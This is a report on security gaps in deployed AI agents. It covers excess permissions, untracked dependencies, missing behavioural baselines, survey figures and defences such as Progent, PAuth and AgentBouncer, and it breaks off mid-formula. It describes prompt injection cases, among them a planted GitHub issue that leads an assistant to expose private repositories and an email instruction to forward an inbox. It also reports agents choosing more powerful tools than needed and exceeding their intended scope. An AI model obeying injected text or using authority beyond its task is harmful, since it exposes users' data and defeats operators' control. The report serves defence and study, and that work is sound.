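# Excessive permissions, untracked dependencies and missing behavioural baselines in deployed AI agents

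## What an agent may do, what it does and what it is built from

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on other systems by calling tools. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. A program around the model, called the harness, runs the loop by passing on the model's tool calls and returning the results. Organisations now run such agents in production with working credentials for code, mail and databases. Three weaknesses recur in these deployments. The agent may be able to do more than its work requires. Its operator may lack a full list of the components that could alter the agent's behaviour if they changed. There may also be no record of the agent's normal behaviour to compare unusual actions with.

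Excess permission is an old problem. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Agents complicate the problem because one action involves several parties. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses an action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different.

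### The path of one tool call

Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) of one repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The assistant reaches GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools that separate programs, called MCP servers, offer. The call then takes this path:

1. The harness asks the server which tools it offers. For each tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments.
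2. The harness gives the model these definitions together with the developer's request.
3. The model writes a structured call, here to a tool named `list_issues`, with the repository's owner and name as arguments.
4. The harness sends the call to the server, which turns it into a request to GitHub's programming interface (API) and attaches a credential, in this case an access token that the developer created earlier.
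5. GitHub checks the token and returns the issues. Their text travels back through the server and the harness to the model, which reads it and chooses the next call.

The choice of tool lies with the model; the term in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the standard's specification, is "model-controlled".

Permission checks can happen at three points on this path, the first of which is the harness. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the "host", the application that contains the model, responsible for consent and security policy. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to deny any call. It is unclear how much protection this gives. Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites this figure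 in arguing that approval shifts the burden to users. Those users were not necessarily careless, since most of the prompts may have been for harmless calls.

The tool server can check permissions next, though Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A remote server that follows the specification must reject any token meant for a different server, and it should refuse a call that the token's scope (a named set of permissions) does not cover. A server on the developer's own machine skips these token checks and takes its credentials from the local environment.

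GitHub's API makes the last check, but whether the server first hides any tools depends on the kind of token, as GitHub (2026) explains in a release note. With a classic token, the server looks up the token's scopes and hides the tools that fall outside them. With a fine-grained token, which a developer can restrict to chosen repositories and operations, the server shows every tool and leaves enforcement to the API.

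Only the harness has both the developer's request and the proposed call, so neither the server nor the API can check whether the call serves the request. MCP deliberately keeps the full conversation with the host, so the server receives only the call, and GitHub receives a valid token and an operation that the token allows. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which establishes whether this action is allowed for this person and this task. A valid token only partly establishes authorization.

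### Four sets of permissions

Parkinson and colleagues define a permission as an operation paired with the resource on which someone may perform it, such as reading issues in repository A. Four sets of permissions matter for an agent.

- **Granted permissions** are the operations on resources that policies and credentials explicitly give the agent.
- **Effective authority** is everything the agent can in fact cause to happen, including through inherited roles, shared credentials and tool servers.
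- **Exercised permissions** are the part of its effective authority that the agent used in a given period.
- **Needed permissions** are the smallest set with which the agent can do its legitimate work.

An agent's exercised permissions always fall within its effective authority, because effective authority covers everything the agent can cause. No other pair of sets has to have one inside the other. The assistant's token may allow it to delete files even though it has never done so, which makes that permission granted but unused. The assistant may also need a permission that it has not exercised in the period under review, such as permission to publish a quarterly release.

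An agent can also gain authority that nobody decided to grant it. If a developer gives an assistant a token originally created for personal use, the assistant gains access to every repository the token covers, including ones the developer has forgotten. If authority is issued to the agent's own identity instead of being delegated by a user, an administrator at least has to choose what the agent receives. Even then, the agent may be able to do more than the administrator's list shows, because a tool server can use the full scope of any credentials it holds.

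Agents may also use more powerful permissions than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kaiyue Yang and others tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios. The agents could choose between a more powerful tool and a weaker one that would have been enough. Six of the 11 picked the more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. An operator who saw only the logs of those runs would have found the stronger permission in regular use.

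### The coding assistant in numbers

According to Parkinson and colleagues, if the developer's token is a classic one with the "repo" scope, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. To summarise the open issues of one repository, it needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

The tool list published by GitHub (2026) supports the count. In version 1.4.0 of the server, the default configuration contains 39 tools that such a token can use. Sixteen of them are write tools: six change repositories, seven change pull requests (proposed changes to code) and three change issues. They include one that deletes a file and one that merges a pull request. The task needs only `list_issues` and `issue_read`.

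Surplus permissions multiply with the number of repositories. Parkinson and colleagues imagine a developer with access to 50 repositories, 48 of them private. The task needs only two tool-repository combinations, but 40 tools across 50 repositories give about 2,000, about 800 of which allow writing. The count is rough because a few tools, such as the one that creates a repository, do not act on an existing one.

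The assistant's effective authority can grow without any change to the token. If the developer turns on the server's optional toolsets, the assistant can use the same token to start automated build workflows and read alerts about leaked secrets. If the assistant can also run shell commands, and the token is stored in a settings file on the same machine, the assistant can read the token and call GitHub directly, regardless of which tools the server exposes.

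A developer could reduce the excess permissions by configuring the server to offer only the two tools, or by creating a fine-grained token with read access to the one repository. But the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may concern another repository. A fixed set of permissions broad enough for every task will therefore often exceed what any single task requires.

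### Why it matters what an agent reads

This surplus would be less dangerous in an ordinary program. If the developer had written a script that fetches the open issues and prints them, anyone could read the code and list every request it would make. The other 1,998 combinations would go unused whatever the issues contained, unless an attacker took over the script itself. The harness's code doesn't limit requests in this way, because it can forward a call to any tool on the list, and the model's choice of call depends on everything in its context: the developer's request, the tool descriptions and the issues it has just read.

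Outsiders can write some of the text an agent reads. In a prompt injection, that text contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. A stranger can put such an instruction in an issue on a public repository. Researchers reported in 2025 that this could lead an assistant to publish its user's private repositories.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database executes it as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. A language model offers no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far and has no inherent boundary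 between instructions and data. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve the application, the model may do so. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by marking untrusted text or training models to give it less weight, but David C thinks they may never be able to prevent such attacks entirely.

He therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, a designer should assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. The maximum damage then depends on the agent's effective authority, however modest its task.

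The limit also depends on which tools are combined. Users routinely combine tools from several Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers in one session, and a post on the protocol's official blog (2026) concludes that risk is a property of the whole session. One server may supply private data, another may bring in a stranger's text and a third may send messages out, though each looks harmless when reviewed alone. A server can also restrict what the agent reads. GitHub (2025) describes a "lockdown mode" in which its server hides content in public repositories written by people who lack permission to change the code. That closes one route for injected text, but it also hides outsiders' bug reports from an assistant that may need to summarise them.

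### What the assistant depends on, and what it normally does

A dependency is any component whose change can alter what the agent does: a package, model, tool server, tool description, skill, prompt or other agent. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. The coding assistant depends on its model, its harness and the GitHub server, among other things, and different parties change these at different times. GitHub released version 1.4.0 of the server on 17 June 2026 and had reached version 1.11.0 by 25 August. A developer who uses GitHub's hosted copy does not install these updates and may not notice them. A configuration file or an environment variable can also replace any tool's description without new code, and the model relies on descriptions when it chooses tools. MCP provides a notification for changes to a server's tool list, but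 the notification does not cover a change in the code behind a tool whose entry stays the same. A bill of materials (BOM), a machine-readable list of a system's components, their versions and their relations, would give the developer a record to compare against when the assistant starts to act differently.

A behavioural baseline is a model of an agent's normal behaviour, built from past traces, where a trace is the ordered record of one run: inputs, tool calls, arguments, results and effects. For the coding assistant, a month of traces might show that a request for a summary leads to one call of `list_issues`, several calls of `issue_read` on the same repository, and an answer. A run that goes on to open files in a private repository and then proposes a change to a public one would depart from that pattern, even though the token allows every step. A deviation score expresses such a departure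 as a number. The pattern can also shift for innocent reasons, for example when a new model version starts to read the comments before the issues; the term for any change in normal behaviour, gradual or sudden, with or without an attack, is drift. David C likewise advises operators to know what normal functioning looks like and to log enough, tool use included, to recognise suspicious activity. (Access-control researchers sometimes use "baseline" for the permissions an agent holds at rest, which is a different thing.)

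### OWASP's list and four views on what to do first

Security practitioners have begun to give these problems common names. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. In their announcement, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, illustrate most of the entries with a reported incident, without saying how often each kind occurs. Three entries correspond to the weaknesses described here:

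- **Identity and privilege abuse** (ASI03) covers agents that, in the summary by TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak inherited credentials or access.
- **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities** (ASI04) concern compromised components, among them tools and prompts.
- **Rogue agents** (ASI10) covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

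The third match is only approximate, because a rogue agent is a kind of failure, whereas a behavioural baseline is a tool for detecting one. A baseline might equally reveal an agent hijacked by an outsider, which OWASP lists separately as goal hijack (ASI01). The entries also overlap. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the exposure of private repositories through GitHub's MCP server as an example of a supply chain vulnerability. Parkinson and colleagues use the same case to illustrate excess authority, and the attack itself worked by prompt injection. An operator can agree with all three descriptions and still not know which weakness to address first.

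There are four views on how operators should control AI agents. Some people would limit an agent's authority before it runs, so that even a hijacked agent can do little harm. Others would let the agent work for a while, record which permissions it uses and remove the rest. Advocates of component tracking want a full inventory of the agent's parts first, because an operator cannot protect or explain an agent whose parts change unnoticed. Advocates of behavioural monitoring would learn the agent's normal behaviour from its traces, then investigate or block whatever departs from it.

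## How common the three gaps are

A few researchers and companies have measured how common these gaps are by examining agents or tool servers directly, mostly for excess permissions. Many more have surveyed security staff about what they believe or remember about their own organisations. These surveys touch on all three gaps, but companies that sell security products paid for nearly all of them.

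### Excess permissions before agents

Software and staff had more permissions than they needed long before AI agents were in use. In 2022, Koishybayev and colleagues examined about 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test code automatically, and classed 99.8% of them as over-privileged. Microsoft reported in 2023 that cloud accounts belonging to people and programs used about 1% of the permissions they held. Neither figure covers language-model agents, and some of the unused permissions in Microsoft's report may still have been needed.

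In the survey for Palo Alto Networks' *Identity Security Landscape* (2026), 96% of more than 2,900 security decision-makers said that human identities had access far beyond what their roles required. If they are right, an agent that uses an employee's account will usually start with excessive permissions.

### Counts of agents and tool servers

Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in the previous 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Some agents run only once a quarter, so an agent that has been idle for 60 days may still be in use. A quarterly agent would have run within 180 days, so 44% is the better estimate of how many were abandoned.

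Idle agents kept their credentials, and outsiders could start about a quarter of them with an unsigned request. Across all the agents, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning they accepted requests to start without being able to verify them. In some cases, anyone who knew the right web address could start the agent.

Arrakis also found at least one "exposure" in 82% of agents, but this is a poor measure of excess permissions. Seventy percent of agents had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive, a broad class that includes marketing platforms and AI services. Of those agents, 99.4% had no verified protection against data loss on that connection. If Arrakis counted this as an exposure, missing data protection alone accounts for most of the 82%. Help Net Security gives no separate share for agents with excessive permissions, though it reports that 19% used keys that never expired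 and were stored in the agent's configuration.

The sample also limits how far the telemetry generalises to other companies. All the agents belonged to Arrakis's customers, and the published account does not include their number, so one company with hundreds of forgotten agents could have contributed much of the 76%.

Tool servers are easier to study than deployments because much of their code is public. In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) catalogued 21,097 listings of MCP servers from nine registries and looked for file access beyond a server's purpose. They focused on servers that run on the user's own machine, which typically have all of the user's file permissions even if the user has approved only one narrow operation. Of the 4,806 servers that the team could start and classify, 787 (16.4%) could access files although their main function was something else.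 The team calls this a coarse screening signal, because a server that stores an agent's notes or helps write code has good reason to use files.

They then tested selected candidates for actual leaks, in three steps:

1. They planted a file of credentials outside the folders that the tool needed and tried to make the tool return its contents.
2. They put the server in a sandbox that allowed only the needed folders and checked that an ordinary request still worked.
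3. They repeated the attack inside the sandbox and checked that the credentials no longer came back.

In 150 cases the attack worked on the open machine but failed in the sandbox, while ordinary use continued. Reports to developers also led to 13 security advisories, two of them about Anthropic's server for Git, the version-control program. The server's `git_add` tool, which selects files for the next saved version of a project, accepted a file from outside the project, and a second tool then displayed its contents. An attacker only needed to get the file's path into the agent's call, for example by prompt injection.

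The 150 cases are strong evidence that some servers have more authority than their descriptions suggest. They do not show how common such servers are, because the team tested only candidates that its screening had flagged as likely to leak.

A third count comes from the AI Risk Quadrant, a project by independent researchers that scored 100 commercial and publicly available agent products on their attack surface, the damage they could do and their defences. Help Net Security reported the results in *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). A product's score is weak evidence about any one deployment, because the operator chooses how much the agent is connected to.

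### What staff say about excess permissions

Two surveys of IT and security staff seem to conflict. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 for Aembit, which sells access management for agents. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require (53% somewhat and 21% strongly). Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research and consulting firm, asked 202 IT and security decision-makers a similar question for Cequence, another security vendor. TechInformed reports that 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed.

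The two samples differ, but the wording probably explains much of the contrast. CSA's statement was about AI agents in general, and respondents could agree with it without having examined any. EMA asked people to judge agents that many of them were responsible for.

EMA's question about practice is more informative than either. Only 33% of its respondents said that new agents receive just the access their task requires, while 38% said that agents get broad standing access with periodic reviews. So at least 61% of the sample must have been confident about their agents' access without limiting it to the task at the start. That confidence would be justified only if later reviews removed the excess access.

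CSA's results suggest that some of the excess permissions come from shared or inherited access. When asked how agents identify themselves, 43% of respondents said agents use a shared service account and 31% said agents act under a person's identity (respondents could give more than one answer). About half (52%) said agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for a person or another system.

According to Waxell's *AI Agents Touch 2x Approved Data*, 1Password, which sells credential management, surveyed 1,000 IT, security and engineering professionals at US companies with at least 250 employees between 26 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 53% of technical employees said they themselves give agents overly permissive access. People know their own conduct better than their whole organisation's, but each respondent had to decide what "overly permissive" meant. Forty percent of the developers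 said they had granted access that stays live after the task ends. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of IT and security leaders surveyed by Delinea, an identity-security company, had no automatic way to withdraw an AI tool's access at the end of a session.

### Why figures for agents exceeding their scope differ

Estimates of the share of organisations that have had an agent exceed its limits range from about a quarter to nine in ten. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports the low figures, which come from a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. About a quarter of respondents reported each of three events in the past year: an agent connected to a system without approval, accessed data it should not have seen, or took an unapproved action. The article names no sponsor for the survey,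 but it quotes a vice-president of Illumio, a security company, on the results.

Ben Kliger, chief executive of Zenity, calls scope violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations" in the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) publication *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Zenity paid for the survey. Only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions, and Kliger apparently counted everyone else. In CSA's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026), 53% said their agents do so "occasionally or sometimes". CSA does not break down the other 39%, who may have answered "rarely", "often" or "don't know".

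Other figures fall in between. For example, Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports a figure from 1Password, and AIwire (2025) reports an older one from SailPoint, an identity-security company.

| Survey | Respondents | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor named, via Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers; dates not stated | An agent got into data it should not have seen, past year | About 25% |
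| SailPoint, via AIwire | Survey of 2025 | Agents accessed unauthorised systems | 39% |
| 1Password, via Help Net Security | 1,000 US technical staff, May to June 2026 | Agents reach data outside their approval | About 40% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Agents exceed intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | 53% |
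| EMA for Cequence, via TechInformed | 202 decision-makers at organisations with 1,000 or more employees; report of August 2026 | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |

The surveys measure different things. EMA's 65% consists of 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the 29% as a share of the affected companies, which would make it 19% of the whole sample, but the two parts add up to 65% only if both are shares of all respondents. Delinea's survey includes suspected incidents, since it covers IT and security leaders who "reported or suspected" that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its task. 1Password's figure may describe access that agents hold all the time rather than particular incidents.

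"Exceeding permissions" is also ambiguous. An agent cannot exceed its effective authority, so respondents who say that an agent exceeded its permissions usually mean that it did something its credentials allowed but nobody intended. CSA's example is a purchasing agent that is supposed to suggest suppliers but instead emails one to request a quote. Whether that counts as a violation depends on what the person who set up the agent intended. Unless they wrote it down, two employees of the same company could answer differently.

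All of these figures are shares of organisations or respondents, so they also depend on how many agents each organisation has. If each agent has an independent chance *p* of going out of scope in a year, an organisation with *n* agents has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of seeing at least one case. If *p* is 1%, this is about 10% with 10 agents and 63% with 100. A figure like EMA's 65% could therefore arise even if very few agents misbehave. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between 1 and 100 agents, which covers both examples.

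Finally, organisations report only the violations they notice. One that keeps detailed records will find more than one that keeps none, even if their agents behave identically, so a low figure could mean either that the agents behave well or that the logging is poor.

### Inventories, records and baselines

How much visibility organisations report also depends on how specific the question is. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Both answers can be true, because a dashboard can list the databases an agent connects to without showing what the agent did there. Only the 49% claimed to have the kind of record needed to reconstruct an incident.

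In a survey of 1,625 IT and security leaders by Rubrik, a data-security company, only 23% said they had full visibility of the agents in their environments. Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* notes that Rubrik considers even this figure a likely overestimate.

Some evidence suggests that organisations overstate their visibility of agents. In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals for Token Security, which sells identity security for agents. Of the respondents, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they did not know about in the past year, so at least half must have reported both (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). A discovery can also be a sign that monitoring works, so the survey does not support CSA's headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents now.

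In EMA's survey, 53% of respondents had an automated, centralised inventory of their agents, 18% kept one by hand and 28% had only partial visibility, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. The widely repeated finding that 47% cannot reliably list their agents combines the last two groups, but some of the manual lists may be complete, especially where there are few agents. In Baron's report, 63% of respondents agreed that different teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently, so two teams could count the same systems and reach different totals.

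A company could know about every agent it runs and still miss a change to a model, skill or tool description that an agent depends on. The closest question in EMA's survey was about MCP servers. Dasher (2026), in *Agents Without Guardrails*, a post on Cequence's blog, reports that 56.4% of organisations limit agents' MCP connections to an approved list, and that 49% of those have a dedicated team that regularly maintains and audits the list. That is about 28% of the whole sample. Even a well-kept list may omit the servers' versions and the current text of their tool descriptions, so 28% probably overestimates how many organisations track this one type of dependency. None of these surveys gives a usable figure for how many organisations keep a full bill of materials for their agents.

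The evidence on behavioural baselines is weaker still. The surveys cover record-keeping, which a baseline would need, and detection, which it would support, but they do not measure how many organisations have built one. Forty-six percent of EMA's respondents could not easily and completely produce a record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Those organisations would struggle to build a baseline, and the others may store their logs without modelling normal behaviour. Only 32% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and some of them may use fixed rules that need no baseline, such as a cap on the number of records an agent can download.

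### How far to trust the figures

The two firmest findings are narrow, and neither gives the share of all production agents that have excess permissions. Under controlled conditions, Huang and colleagues made some MCP servers disclose files that the servers' tools had no reason to touch. Arrakis found that many of its customers' enabled agents had not run for months but still had working access. Arrakis is also a seller, but its figures come from recorded runs, which depend less on memory or opinion.

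Almost all the other evidence comes from surveys paid for by companies that sell products to address these gaps. Aembit, Zenity and Token Security each financed a CSA survey and helped write the questionnaire, although CSA's analysts interpreted the answers. A sponsor can influence the results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and publicising the most alarming answer.

Survey answers are more credible when respondents admit a weakness in their own practice, because they have little reason to exaggerate it. On that basis, most large organisations probably give new agents more access than the task requires, and a large minority probably cannot readily reconstruct what an agent did last month. The surveys are much weaker evidence of how often agents act outside their scope, because each counts different events and none gives a rate per agent or per run.

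## The case for limiting an agent's authority in advance

The best argument for limiting an agent's access in advance is that the limit can be enforced outside the model. A developer can tell a model never to touch private repositories, but the model may misread the instruction, lose track of it or follow instructions in a stranger's text instead. If the agent's credential does not grant access to private repositories, or a program between the model and GitHub blocks the call, the agent cannot access them, whatever the model has read or decided.

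The idea goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in an article. They defended it because it limits the damage from an accident or error, so nobody has to know beforehand what will go wrong. Applying it involves two other principles from the article, *complete mediation*, which means checking every access, and *fail-safe defaults*, which means refusing whatever nobody has explicitly permitted. Surapani and colleagues apply complete mediation to agents. They want a decision at each tool call instead of a single decision at the start, when the agent receives a broad credential.

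Tool calls are a convenient place for such a check. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) points out that an agent affects the outside world only through these calls, and that each has a fixed structure of a name and typed arguments. An ordinary program can compare these with a list of rules without interpreting the model's reasoning. An injected instruction can then change which calls the agent requests, but the rules still determine which ones run.

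Official advice now follows the same reasoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in May 2026, tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of its scenarios, an organisation avoids friction by giving a purchasing agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. In another scenario, a support agent relies on authorization decisions stored at start-up, so a compromised component can still reach account-management functions. Checking authorization on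 each request would have prevented this. Both scenarios are invented illustrations, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

Microsoft, which sells identity-management software, published more specific advice in July 2026. It warns against substituting prompts, or assurances that the agent will only do one thing, for hard authorization limits. It also describes how limits erode. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to involve only reading. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, someone grants wide write access instead of designing a new role.

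### A separate identity and short-lived credentials

Microsoft recommends starting by giving each agent its own identity, with a named owner and a stated purpose. If the coding assistant had its own GitHub identity instead of using the developer's personal token, the logs would distinguish its actions from the developer's, and anyone who suspected a problem could disable the assistant without locking the developer out. A credential shared by several agents offers neither benefit, yet the survey for Aembit found that many organisations let agents use a shared service account.

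An agent's access can be limited in scope and duration. Microsoft recommends separate roles for small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, and for reading and writing. The agent keeps its identity but loses any higher permissions when the workflow that needs them ends. GitHub already supports part of this. According to Parkinson and colleagues, an app registered with GitHub can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, so a stolen token soon stops working.

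The check should also cover who is asking. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises operators to pass the agent's identity and the original user's context with every call. The agencies' guidance gives an example of what can happen otherwise, in which a patching agent with wide file access deletes the firewall logs because someone outside the privileged IT group asked it to.

Credentials are still too coarse to express most tasks. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to transfer $100 to Bob. Under OAuth, the standard by which web services usually grant access to other programs, the bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers. The resulting token would let the agent send any amount to anyone. A cap of $500 would still let it pay $499 when the user had asked for $100.

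### Rules over tool names and arguments

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, checks a call's arguments as well as its tool. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under stated conditions and specifies what happens to a blocked call. In simplified notation, a rule might look like this:

```
allow send_slack_msg
when { to == "alice" }
fallback: return an error message
```

This rule lets the agent send Slack messages only to the account "alice". Progent applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent receives an error message explaining the refusal, so it can continue the task another way.

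People do not have to write such rules for every task. A language model drafts them from the user's request, before it has seen any outside text, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email:

1. The initial rules allow the agent only to search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow three more tools, which read email, look up Slack details and send Slack messages.
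3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model narrows the last rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so the call fails.
5. The agent posts the summary and finishes the task.

The expansion in step 2 is a weak point, because an attacker's text could reach the model in the same way and ask for new permissions too. Progent therefore applies a policy change automatically only if it narrows the policy, meaning that it allows no new calls. To check this, Progent uses a solver, a program that tests logical formulas, to look for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the solver finds one, the change needs approval, so the set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval.

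Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that handle banking, travel, Slack and office work. Attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and in 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents performed their legitimate tasks about as well with Progent as without it.

In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee stops nothing in that setting, so most of the protection came from the model that drafted the rules. Keeping the initial rules unchanged throughout the run cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

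*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people easily get wrong, and because hostile text in a tool's result may cause an update that loosens those policies. The solver shows when an update loosens a policy, but someone still has to reject the update.

Rules like these also cannot stop an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires. Shi and colleagues mention attacks that persuade an agent to favour the attacker's product among several valid options. Similarly, the coding assistant could write a misleading summary of the issues without making a forbidden call.

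### Fitting the limits to the task

An operator can also shorten the list of tools offered to the model. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restricts this list at each step. It is designed to avoid both unnecessary permissions and failures to call a tool that the agent needs. While summarising issues, the coding assistant might be offered `list_issues` and then `issue_read`, but never the tool that merges a pull request. This is a firm limit only if the harness also refuses calls to hidden tools, because the model could still call one whose name appears in its input.

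A list of permitted tools also does not restrict the arguments an agent passes to them. In the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simple filter, in which a model chose the necessary tools once, before the run. The filter disrupted legitimate work more than Progent did and let through more attacks, because each tool was either missing or fully available. A filter that changes at every step, like AgenTRIM's, may do better.

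Sharma and colleagues come closest to exact permissions. In their scheme, PAuth, the user's request is itself the authorization, and each service works out which calls the request implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their balance at Citi, a bank, from their account at Chase, another bank:

1. The user's request goes to the services involved as well as to the agent.
2. A language model at Chase translates the request into a formula for the call that Chase should expect: a transfer from the user to Citi, equal to the Citi balance divided by four.
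3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed record, which the agent cannot forge or rewrite.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 and attaches the record. Chase confirms that the figure came from Citi, does the division and accepts the payment.

If the agent tried to pay $101, or to send $100 to anyone else, Chase would ask the user first. Only step 2 uses the language model. The later comparison is ordinary computation, so nothing the agent reads during the task can affect it.

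Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on a benchmark they built from 100 legitimate tasks and 634 altered calls. PAuth accepted every task and blocked every altered call. In 44 of the tasks, the agent had to make at least three calls. Without PAuth, a user who wanted the same assurance would have had to check each call, including intermediate results. Others need to confirm these perfect scores, because the team built the benchmark itself. The design also assumes that every service runs a language model that translates requests correctly, and that users review each request carefully before they send it.

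The request must also be unambiguous. A payment request can be, but a request to fix a failing build does not imply any particular edit, so GitHub would have no formula to check the edit against. PAuth therefore suits tasks whose steps follow from the request, and those tasks least need an agent's judgement.

### Checking what a tool really does

Progent and PAuth both check a call by its name and arguments, but a tool may do more than its name suggests. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool named `validate_patch` that checks a proposed code change but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Neither the call nor its result shows the deletion.

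AgentBouncer therefore works at a lower level, on system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It pauses each supervised request before it takes effect and looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a preset list of common requests. If it finds neither, and no earlier approval covers the wider folder or resource, a language model decides. The model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason, and assesses how necessary and how safe the request is. The less necessary the request seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe. A denied request fails with an ordinary permission error while the rest of the tool keeps running, so in the example the file survives and the assistant still completes its task.

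Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer against 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four routes: prompt injection, malicious tools, malicious scripts already on the machine and repositories whose tests trigger the attack. The attacks succeeded 99.4% of the time against an unprotected agent and 10.6% of the time against one with AgentBouncer.

That leaves about 36 successful attacks. AgentBouncer can handle requests that nobody foresaw, but it lacks the certainty that makes advance limits attractive, because its judge is another language model that reads the agent's own reasons, which an injected instruction may have shaped. If a token has no access to private repositories, an agent can't use it to read them, whatever instructions are injected.

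### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege* for agents whose work changes from task to task. Under this scheme, an agent holds a small amount of authority by default. Its owner sets an envelope, the most authority the agent may hold without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can borrow a permission for a limited time, called a lease, and each lease draws on a budget that refills steadily. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. In the paper's example, a lease lasts 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

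Some combinations of properties are forbidden whatever the budget. The main one comes from the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline that bars any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for changing things or sending data out. A session keeps these properties even after the permission has lapsed, because the agent may still remember what it read.

The cost per minute of everything the agent has borrowed is

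cost = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

where the sum covers all borrowed permissions and the terms have these meanings:

- *w* is the power of a permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
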